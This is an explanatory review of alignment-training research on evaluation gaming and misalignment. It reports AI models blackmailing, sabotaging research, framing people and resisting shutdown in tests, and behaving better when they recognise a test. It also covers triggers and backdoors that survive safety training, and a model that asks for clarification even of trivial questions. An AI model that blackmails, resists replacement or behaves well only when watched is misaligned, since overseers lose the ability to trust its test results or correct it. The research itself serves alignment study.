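Before trying less direct methods, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios that resembled the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. For example, the AI might be able to sabotage a competing system or avoid a shutdown. They fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on responses to these scenarios, then measured its average rate of misbehaviour in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic finished pretraining Sonnet 4 before publishing the blackmail scenario, so the model could not have read about it.

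| Training data | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| About 10,000 transcripts of good behaviour | 15% |
| Transcripts that also reason about ethics | about 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much data | about 1% |

For the first set of transcripts, a language model filtered out every response in which the AI took the unethical option. The remaining 10,000 all showed the right action in a situation very similar to the test, but training on them reduced misbehaviour by only about a third. Training on responses selected by the scoring model from Anthropic's reinforcement learning worked even less well. The researchers suspect that this model was poor at judging such situations.

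To get better responses, the researchers added an instruction to the system prompt while generating them and deleted it before training. In the most effective version, they told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to be transparent and to leave final decisions to humans. The AI also declined the unethical option in these transcripts, but it was more likely to explain why. In one, it called a change to performance data falsification and planned to object openly to the rule behind it. The results were similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the difference between 15% and 3% wasn't due to the amount of data.

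Kutasov and colleagues conclude that admirable reasoning teaches a model more than the right action alone. The first set's weak result may also have a more mundane explanation, which is that the set consisted of the kind of response the model already gave most of the time, with the failures removed. Training on such responses makes a common behaviour somewhat more common, whereas the added instruction produced responses the model would seldom have given without it.

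Training on near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour in the wide range of situations that Kutasov and colleagues used as a held-out test. This test was an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, in which one model sets up situations for the model under test and another scores its behaviour. Training on a different dataset, in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, matched the best result in the blackmail-style tests with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and did better on the held-out test.

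Two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were trained on near-copies of the tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action twice in about 52,000 runs of the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. According to Kutasov and colleagues, however, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either Claude 4.6 model in situations very different from those in its training.

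This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the later models differ from Sonnet 4.5 in many other ways. Sonnet 4.5 was also not badly behaved for its time. Its overall misbehaviour score in the automated assessment was less than half that of Sonnet 4, so some part of its training had improved its behaviour more widely. But anyone who looked only at the 52,000 runs would have thought Opus 4.5 could not improve on it.

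### Why the low score can mislead

The blackmail test was useful because it revealed a wider problem. Few companies will have an agent that discovers both an affair and a plan to replace it, so a developer who eliminates blackmail in that scenario gains little unless the agent's behaviour also improves in other situations.

Suppose half of all new models have the wider problem and misbehave in 22% of test scenarios, while the other half never misbehave. If a model behaves well in 50 independent scenarios, the developer can be almost certain it is sound, because a faulty model would do so only about 4 times in a million. Now suppose training on near-copies of the test scenarios lowers a faulty model's rate of misbehavior to 1% in the test but leaves it unchanged everywhere else. A faulty model then passes all 50 scenarios 61% of the time, and a model that passes still has a 38% chance of being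 faulty. If the rate falls to 2 in 52,000, that chance is almost exactly 50%, the same as before the test.

Running more scenarios of the same kind would not solve this, because it would only measure the new, lower rate more precisely. The old link between the test score and the wider problem was a reduced-form relation. It held while developers used the test only to measure models, and stopped holding when they trained on copies of the test. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

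### Did the model learn to recognise tests?

Near-copies could also lower the score by teaching the model to recognise such scenarios as tests and behave well for that reason. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT means chain of thought) describes this risk. If the same process generates the training scenarios and the tests, and neither looks like ordinary use, a model can learn to distinguish both from ordinary use, and would then resemble the households in Lucas's argument.

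Even before this training, models behaved differently when they thought they were being tested. In one version of the 2025 blackmail scenario, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 that it was either in a test or in real use and should consider which before acting. Over 500 runs, the model concluded that it was in a test 64.8% of the time and in real use 21.4% of the time. It blackmailed Kyle in 6.5% of the runs it judged to be tests and 55.1% of those it judged to be real.

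From those figures, the model's overall blackmail rate was between 16% and 30%, compared with at least 86% when nobody raised the question. Raising it therefore changed the model's behaviour a great deal. The difference between the two groups is harder to interpret because, as Anthropic points out, a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its actions.

The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 said, unprompted, that it might be in a test in 16.6% of runs, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. When the institute asked the models to distinguish tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as its predecessors. Training seems to have made it more likely to consider that it was being tested without making it better at detecting tests. Anthropic did not fully know why, but suspected that the cause was its expanded harmlessness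 training, which covered behaviours broadly similar to those in some of the tests.

Anthropic's researchers tested how much this mattered by identifying 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed related to fiction, fakery or testing, and steering the model away from each in turn. The table compares the results with Sonnet 4's.

| Test scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misbehaviour without steering | Highest rate with steering | Sonnet 4 |
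|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very similar to training scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

In the scenarios most like Sonnet 4.5's training, suppressing recognition raised its misbehaviour most of the way to Sonnet 4's level. In the research sabotage test, it raised misbehaviour very little. Recognition therefore explains part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement, and perhaps most of it where the test was closest to the training data.

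The figures are rough. The highest of 14 results from 100 prompts tends to overstate the typical effect, and most directions produced rates between 0% and 5%. But steering may have left some recognition intact. Steering along random directions caused no misbehaviour, which makes it less likely that the model was simply malfunctioning.

The held-out assessment can help separate the two explanations because it is also a test. A model that had learned to behave well whenever it recognised a test should have improved there too, but Kutasov and colleagues found no such improvement after training on near-copies. This favours the explanation that the model learned a narrow lesson about one kind of scenario. The result is not conclusive, because the assessment's situations may have looked more realistic and so been harder to recognise as tests. With a filter to remove implausible situations, Sonnet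 4.5 objected that something looked like a test or a trick in only about 13% of transcripts.

Anthropic declined to publish full scores for Claude Haiku 4.5 on its agentic misalignment tests, according to a passage from the model's system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The company withheld them because the model had often mentioned being in a test, and Anthropic expected that it recognised the scenarios even when it didn't say so.

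Newer models are better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three major companies did better than its predecessors. The study did not measure whether models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

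Models can mention tests unprompted less often even as they detect them more often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's results for Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. When the institute asked after each interaction, detection of tests rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, while spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who counted only the mentions would have thought that the problem was going away. The rise in detection also complicates the comparison between Sonnet 4.5 and the later models, since Opus 4.6 might have behaved better in Anthropic's assessment partly because it recognised the test.

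Reading the model's activations doesn't yet solve this. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to add a particular symbol to its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. None of the methods they tried could reliably predict the symbol from the activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that six open models all had internal signals that distinguished tests from ordinary conversation, but these signals were almost unrelated to whether a model mentioned a test.

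Researchers disagree about how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing thoughts about a test changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so had at most a small effect on the answers of open reasoning models. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, but that this had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one leading model because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

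### When training on the test makes sense

Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for narrow faults, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak. If a model's only problem is that it answers harmful requests when they are phrased in the past tense, training it to refuse those requests removes the problem, and a test made of such requests still measures everything the developer wanted to know. They regard blackmail in the 2025 tests as a sign of a much broader failure, which direct training would leave in place even if it stopped the blackmail.

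A developer cannot always tell in advance which kind of fault a test has exposed. To find out, it can train an experimental model on near-copies of the test and see whether results on a different test also improve. It can then train the released model differently, which keeps the original test usable. Anthropic has not trained any released model since Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on near-copies of the blackmail tests.

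However, keeping test scenarios out of the training data does not fully protect a test. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their datasets and judged them largely by the same three tests. A dataset chosen this way may score low partly because of luck or features peculiar to those tests, which is one reason to check it on an assessment that was not used to choose it.

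## Misbehaviour that survives further training on harmless conversations

Anthropic found that training a model to behave well in blackmail-like scenarios did little to improve its behaviour elsewhere. But training a model to behave badly in one narrow way can affect its behaviour much more widely. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

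A developer who suspects that some training data is bad can mix in harmless conversations or train on them afterwards. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested both remedies in *Conditional misalignment*. The resulting models did well on the usual test questions, but some still showed conditional misalignment, meaning that they misbehaved only when a prompt resembled the bad training data.

The usual test has eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly or what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another model scores each answer, and the researchers count coherent answers with a very low alignment score as misaligned. As Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Betley and colleagues picked these eight questions after seeing the results. The misalignment rate was 20% on them and only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The rates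 below are therefore useful for comparing models but don't predict how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

### Three attempts to dilute or repair bad training

In the first experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 80% were normal and 20% were fish or seafood dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. The researchers then rewrote the questions to mention fish or the sea. The misalignment rate was 8.7% when a user was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% when a user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when a user was planning a seafood dinner party with historical figures. None of these users asked for a recipe, so the bad behaviour had spread to new subjects, but it still depended on a mention of fish or the sea. This dependence was weaker in GPT-4.1, which also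 gave some misaligned answers to the standard questions.

The second experiment mixed insecure code with harmless conversations. Without a cue, GPT-4o's misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% in every mix, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When a system prompt told the model to put its answer in a code template, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. Making 10% of the data harmless was thus enough to make the model look aligned on the standard questions, but raising that share to 80% hardly improved its answers under the coding prompt. GPT-4.1 had higher rates under that prompt, at 31.2% and 43.3% in the same two mixes.

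A developer could easily miss this misbehaviour. Suppose 1% of test prompts resemble the coding prompt and the model never misbehaves on the others. A random test of 200 prompts would produce no misaligned answers about 64% of the time.

In the third experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then tried to correct it by training it further on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. After 10,000, the misalignment rate was close to zero on the standard questions and 0.41% under the coding prompt, which the paper describes as ten times higher. The test used eight questions, with 100 answers to each from each of three training runs, so 0.41% is about 10 answers out of 2,400, and a tenth of that is one answer. The factor of ten is therefore very uncertain, and the paper elsewhere gives the standard rate as 0.1% or 0%. But some misbehaviour probably survived, because the original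 GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the coding prompt and the researchers found the same pattern in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

The repair greatly reduced misbehaviour on questions with the trigger, and reduced it even further on the standard questions. The paper's text gives no triggered rate for GPT-4o just before the repair, but the model trained on 90% insecure code had a rate of 25.0%. If the unrepaired model's rate was at least that high, the harmless conversations cut it by a factor of about 60 or more.

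Training on harmless conversations afterwards evidently worked much better than mixing them in. One likely reason is that the mix still trains the model on insecure code, so recognising a coding context keeps lowering its training loss. Later training on harmless conversations alone doesn't reward the old behaviour. But if those conversations contain no coding cues, they don't directly train the model to behave well when such cues appear.

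### Why general safety data leaves the cue in place

In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) explain conditional misalignment in a way that closely matches Rules A and B. They divide a prompt into the situation the user describes and the request. In a dataset of bad medical advice, medical situations and medical requests both occur only with bad answers. A model could learn to give bad answers to medical requests, or to give them whenever the user mentions a medical situation. Training on general safety data can't separate these rules, because the data doesn't pair a medical situation with a good answer.

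Their remedy is to supply that missing combination. They take a sentence from the suspect data that describes a situation, attach it to an ordinary harmless request, and keep the request's original good answer. They don't need to know what is wrong with the data to do this. They tested the remedy on Qwen 2.5 7B, which they fine-tuned on bad security, legal or medical advice. The table shows the misalignment rate on general questions that followed a sentence about a situation in the same field. Every row but the first adds the same number of safety examples.

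| Safety data added | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| General requests | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half with everyday situations attached | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half with situations from the suspect data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

On questions without a cue, general safety data alone had already lowered the rate from 34–38% to 1.9–5.6%. The added situations made little difference there, so the usual test would not have shown their benefit. The added situations make the cue a worse predictor of the answer, as do the harmless requests that Xue and colleagues used against over-refusal.

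The remedy stops the bad behaviour from spreading but doesn't remove it. When users asked directly for advice in the field, 93% to 99% of the answers were still bad. The method also covers only cues that occur in the suspect prompts, and Mai and Kaczér tested it on one fairly small model.

Researchers disagree about what the cue activates. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning teaches a model a general character, which can stay dormant until a prompt triggers it. This would explain why the misbehaviour is so varied once the cue is present. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rejects that account. It reports that a fine-tuned model's answers tended to be worse the closer its internal representation of the test prompt was to those of the training data, with an average correlation of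 −0.73 between distance and bad behaviour across 12 settings. Both could be right if similarity determines when a model misbehaves and a learned character determines how. But Li and colleagues also found no general direction for misalignment that carried over between models, which is harder to reconcile with a single bad character.

### Inoculation prompting

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, is to change the prompts in the bad data. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes it before using the model. For example, if the training data contains code that works only on the supplied tests, the prompt asks for such code. Training then puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves when nobody asks for bad code. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that this method reduced unwanted behaviour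 in four settings without much loss of the skills they wanted to teach. Instructions that drew out more of the behaviour before training worked better as inoculations.

The method deliberately makes bad behaviour depend on a cue, so the original instruction would be expected to bring the behaviour back, but other prompts can do so too. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code with an instruction to be evil. The models then seldom misbehaved by default, but a system prompt about writing code could make them do so, even if it described the code as secure. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts describing GPT-4.1 as truthful or honest had a similar effect after such training. They had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

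The clearest evidence that models respond to wording comes from an experiment with a hidden persona. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. When questions used the same distinctive format as the 90 answers, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. In nine of ten models, this suppressed the persona when the instruction was absent, but the rate was nearly 100% when it was present. A prompt telling the model never to adopt an unexpected character also brought the persona back at substantial rates, though a model following the prompt's meaning would have suppressed it.

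The results varied widely between training runs and between instructions. With a different inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known twentieth-century person might, only close paraphrases of it revived the persona. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that similarity between internal representations is a better predictor of which prompts will revive a behaviour than similarity between the texts. A developer who has the model's weights could use this to look for risky prompts.

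Inoculation seems to work better in conditions closer to those of commercial training. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic researchers found that it cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude. That training used the model's own answers and included written reasoning. To imitate the use of the model's own answers, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions that it had written itself. Under the original instruction, its misalignment rate was 11.6%, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the answers. After training on its own answers, similar and opposite instructions no longer triggered any misalignment.

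A test with DeepSeek-V3.1 examined the effect of written reasoning. The rate of misbehaviour under the original instruction was 18.4% in the basic version, 6.3% when a reasoning model had written the answers but the researchers had deleted its reasoning, and 3.1% when they kept the reasoning. About four-fifths of the improvement occurred without the reasoning, and the researchers suggest that the format of the answers may have contributed.

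Developers can also inoculate only some of the examples. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied datasets in which 95% of the examples combined a wanted behaviour with an unwanted one. They kept the inoculation prompt on those examples but showed the clean 5% more often, under varied ordinary prompts. In all six settings, the unwanted behaviour then appeared less often under prompts that didn't ask for it, and on average the models kept more of the wanted behaviour. Developers have to choose the clean set carefully, because including bad examples does much more damage than leaving out clean ones. As with ContextLift, the improvement came from showing good behaviour in more contexts.

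### Planted triggers and the effect of clean data

Researchers had already shown that safety training can fail to remove a conditional behaviour planted on purpose. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the 2024 sleeper agents study, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave harmfully only when a trigger was present. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising their trigger, so they looked safer even though the harmful behaviour remained. In the experiments on conditional misalignment, the model picked up a trigger from regularities in the data, without anyone having to design one.

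Clean data can even make a trigger work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 3 8B on 970 examples in which the assistant gamed a scoring rule, all with an inoculation prompt. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. They then replaced 80% of the examples with the model's own normal answers to similar tasks, under an ordinary prompt. With only a fifth as many bad examples, the model's rate of misaligned answers rose to 15.7% under the inoculation prompt and was 4.5% under the ordinary one.

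Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the bad data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the model can attribute the behaviour to either, and it tends to choose the task. Clean examples of the same task show that the task isn't responsible, which leaves the trigger. The share of the behaviour that appears when the trigger occurs in ordinary chat is

L = 1 / [1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q n_c)],

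where nₚ is the number of bad examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar the clean tasks are to the bad ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the behaviour with the task and with the trigger, and c is much larger.

With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 bad examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 3%. In a corresponding experiment, the bad examples were number lists for a user called Michael, written by a copy of the model that had been told to answer in German. A model trained on 5,000 of these lists alone never answered in German. With 100,000 ordinary lists for other users added, it answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. The formula doesn't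 explain every result, since a different model learned the behaviour from bad examples alone when it had enough of them.

Clean data strengthened the trigger in Clarke and colleagues' results, where the clean examples lacked the cue, and weakened it in those of Mai and Kaczér, where they contained it. Adding clean examples makes the cue a more reliable sign of bad behaviour unless those examples also contain the cue, in which case it becomes less reliable. A developer who tests a suspect dataset by training on it alone may therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless. The evidence that clean data can strengthen a trigger comes mostly from small language models and data that researchers built for the purpose, so it is unclear how often this happens in commercial training.

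### Good behaviour in the wrong setting

Training a model on advice that is appropriate in one setting can also make it give bad advice in another. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four small open models on such advice. One dataset recommended keeping and sharing research data so that others could check the results. After training on it, the models more often gave similar advice about mobile app users' private data, and their rate of bad answers to privacy questions rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. Training on advice about choosing animals by sex for breeding had a larger effect, raising the rate of bad answers to questions about equal treatment of men and women from at most 3.4% to 29.2–51.1%.

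Filtering the training data for bad answers would not have prevented the misbehaviour, because the answers were good. The usual eight questions would not have revealed it, since the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers to at most 2% of them.

The researchers wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions, which probably made the effect larger. But the rates stayed well above their original levels when another model reworded the privacy questions to be as different as possible. They also found a milder case in an existing public dataset. They selected 391 harmless questions about choosing between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if worried about flat tyres. Training on these produced more unfair answers about groups of people than training on 391 random questions from the same dataset.

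As with conditional misalignment, general safety data worked poorly. Adding 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 training examples did not reliably reduce the bad privacy answers, whereas 50 good answers to privacy questions brought the rate back to its original level. But to know which 50 examples to write, a developer who trains a model on research data would have to think of app users before seeing the failure.

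### How common emergent misalignment is

Emergent misalignment from insecure code occurs in only some models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, were significantly more misaligned in both training runs, while three other models were significantly more misaligned in one run. Larger models were generally more affected (r = 0.67), though with 13 models this correlation could depend on the few largest.

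The figure of 2 in 12 is specific to insecure code. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned on the same test, perhaps because the test also covers harm and safety. The test used unfinished sentences with no particular connection to code, so it may also have missed conditional misalignment that a coding cue might have revealed. Mai and Kaczér's small Qwen model, trained on insecure code, had a misalignment rate of 5.3% on ordinary questions but 11.8% with a coding cue.

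Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned more broadly. In five of the seven training runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early avoided a significant effect and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Stopping early never worked for medical advice. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that no learning schedule for risky financial advice gave much better behaviour for the same training loss. Stopping early may therefore help mainly when the narrow task is very different from the behaviour developers want to protect.

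Early stopping can also leave hidden misbehaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein tested early-stopped models with adversarial prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as its copy trained on secure code, but Qwen3-235B did about as badly as its fully trained version.

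## Training on reasons and principles

Most remedies for conditional misalignment add the kind of example that was missing from the training data, so the developer has to know what is missing. Several developers have therefore tried to teach models the reasons for good behaviour, hoping that the reasons will still apply when the prompts change.

Developers usually start from a document that describes how the model should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes between guiding a model with clear rules and cultivating good judgment. Training based on such documents has sometimes greatly improved behaviour in situations unlike the training data. But the results depend heavily on the quality of the data, and an OpenAI study of a related method found no consistent gain outside questions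 close to its training material.

### Advice about other people's dilemmas

Anthropic's blackmail tests give the AI a dilemma in which it has to act, but in the training data that worked best on these tests, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. For example, a security engineer at a power company says attacks now move faster than staff can authorise a response, and asks how much of the grid the automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. The AI declines to name a figure, asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests automating only small, reversible measures.

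Kutasov and colleagues reached a misbehaviour rate of about 1% by training on only 3 million tokens of such conversations, whereas training on near-copies of the tests had needed 85 million. The model trained on the conversations also did better on the wider automated assessment.

Claude wrote this data in six steps. It divided the constitution into sections, invented scenarios, drafted prompts, revised them, answered them under an instruction to follow the constitution, and rewrote each answer using the relevant section. The misbehaviour rate was 2% without the prompt revision, which is within the margin of error, but 19% without the final rewrite, hardly better than the 22% before any extra training.

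The version without rewriting used the same prompts, so the prompts alone can't explain the improvement. The quality of the answers mattered far more. This doesn't establish that the reasoning in the answers caused the improvement, because rewriting could change the advice as well as the explanation. Sonnet 4 did the rewriting itself, so the training seems to have taught it to do by default what it could already do when given the constitution.

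The training data was also closer to the tests than it looks. The researchers began by describing to Claude the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked for relevant principles. Still, the model applied what it learned about advising people in a chat to acting with tools.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports a similar result for Gemini 3 Flash. Training on advice-style conversations improved the model's behaviour on four kinds of test that differed from the training data, two of them agentic. In one of the four, an auditor adapted its approach over five turns, so the gains extended beyond fixed prompts.

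The Google researchers also found that such data can teach unintended habits. In an early version, many examples showed the model asking for clarification when a question was vague. The model then asked for clarification of everything, even "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but the dataset had too few cases where asking was wrong. A dataset built from principles can therefore still contain surface cues.

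### Documents and stories about a constitution

Developers can also train a model on documents about its principles after pretraining and before fine-tuning it on conversations, a stage often called midtraining. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts that discuss the constitution. They also added more fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, with narration that explains the AIs' decisions.

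Training on a large set of such documents, with an emphasis on stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is much higher than the 22% for Sonnet 4 because it covers only blackmail, in a model that had received only general chat training after pretraining. Adding about 12,000 stories, many of them about ordinary difficult conversations, to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories matter, and think any set of stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

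In these experiments, models that recalled the constitution better also tended to give better answers to open-ended questions and to blackmail less, so the training did more than teach them to recite it. But the models answered differently depending on whether a question asked what Claude believes or what "you" believe, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Google DeepMind had more trouble and spent many weeks without a positive result. Its first midtrained models could list the intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

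Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the gain would last by giving the same reinforcement learning to four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had already trained on constitution documents. Those three kept their advantage on the blackmail-style tests, the questions about the constitution and the automated assessment. This was a fairly easy test, because the reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged. The researchers say they do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards.

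Training on principles may also help against jailbreaks. Lowet and Kurzeja (*Constitutional adapters*, 2026) trained small add-ons to a model's weights on text consistent with a constitution. The text included no harmful requests or jailbreaks, yet the add-ons made models more resistant to jailbreaks, particularly in long conversations. Strengthening the add-ons made the models more resistant still, but also less willing to grant harmless requests.

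### Model Spec Midtraining

Documents might work by changing what a model learns from later examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with preferences about cheese. Its fine-tuning data consists of conversations in which the assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. A model could learn from these conversations to prefer affordable things, American things, or just those cheeses.

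The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that attributed the cheese preferences to affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese data. The first came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents had a weaker effect without the cheese data.

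Bayes' rule shows why the documents can make such a difference. For an ideal learner choosing between the two values,

odds after the cheese data = odds before × P(data | affordability) / P(data | America).

Both values predict the same choices of cheese, so the ratio of probabilities is 1 and the data doesn't change the odds. If the documents have raised the odds in favour of affordability from 1:1 to 20:1, the odds will still be 20:1 after any number of cheese examples. Direct requests also fail to distinguish Rule A from Rule B, so midtraining could in principle settle that choice too.

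Li and colleagues then tried the method on agentic misalignment. Their spec drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence and explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. They trained two models with 32 billion parameters on documents about the spec, then on simple conversations that followed it. The table shows how often the models misbehaved as email agents facing replacement.

| Training | Qwen 2.5 | Qwen 3 |
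|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to the combined result. The documents let the models reach the same performance with 10 to 60 times less conversation data. But with enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen 3 approached zero misbehaviour without any documents. For that model, midtraining may have been a way to reach the same behaviour with fewer conversations, at least as far as this test can measure.

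The experiment is less general than the cheese example for two reasons. Its spec addressed self-preservation, the same motive that the test appeals to. Also, one of the researchers explained in an online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining* that the agentic experiments started from models that already had chat training, whereas the method normally comes before chat training.

Li and colleagues also compared versions of the spec that all contained the same five rules. Adding explanations of the rules reduced misbehaviour, but so did adding detailed subrules of about the same length. Explanations were clearly more effective at reducing how often models reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify a harmful action. In Qwen 2.5, this rate fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules.

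### OpenAI's midtraining study

OpenAI's contrary result used documents from an earlier study, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. About 1% of the training text consisted of synthetic documents about AIs that behave well in high-stakes situations. On questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action, the share of misaligned answers fell from 45% to 9%. The researchers had generated thousands of documents for each of these questions, so the test was close to the training data, but the share also fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which they had generated none.

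The difference persisted after Tice and colleagues gave the models ordinary chat and safety training. When they used a system prompt to ask for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rate was 34% without the documents and 9% with them.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested documents about AI behavior on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy was trained on about 340 million tokens of documents in which AIs behave well, a second on the same amount about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the documents' effect.

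The three copies ranked in the expected order on the questions from Tice and colleagues. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the questions without matching documents.

The order did not hold in the seven chat tests, which covered deception, sabotage of oversight and compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec, among other things. The good and bad documents gave similar results on five of them. The copy trained on good documents did better in a blackmail scenario, while the copy trained on bad documents did better on hard questions about human well-being. Both did at least as well as the copy without documents on all seven tests.

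The agentic tests included impossible coding problems, which a model can pass only by cheating, and tests of covert rule-breaking from an anti-scheming study by Schoen and colleagues (2025), who used covert actions as a stand-in for scheming. The copy trained on good documents did best on tests of collusion between agents and of falsifying logs, but worst on a test that involved checking long documents. The three copies' average scores across all the agentic tests did not differ significantly.

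OpenAI suggests that documents about AI misbehaviour may make the subject more salient to a model, whether the AIs in them behave well or badly. This would explain why documents showing bad behaviour sometimes helped, but it is only a hypothesis, and OpenAI says it has no good explanation for that result.

### Whether the two laboratories disagree

The two laboratories used similar amounts of text, but most other features of their experiments differed.

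| | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discussions of a constitution, and stories about well-behaved AIs | Accounts of AIs choosing a good or bad action in a particular scenario |
| Amount | Over 300 million tokens | About 340 million tokens |
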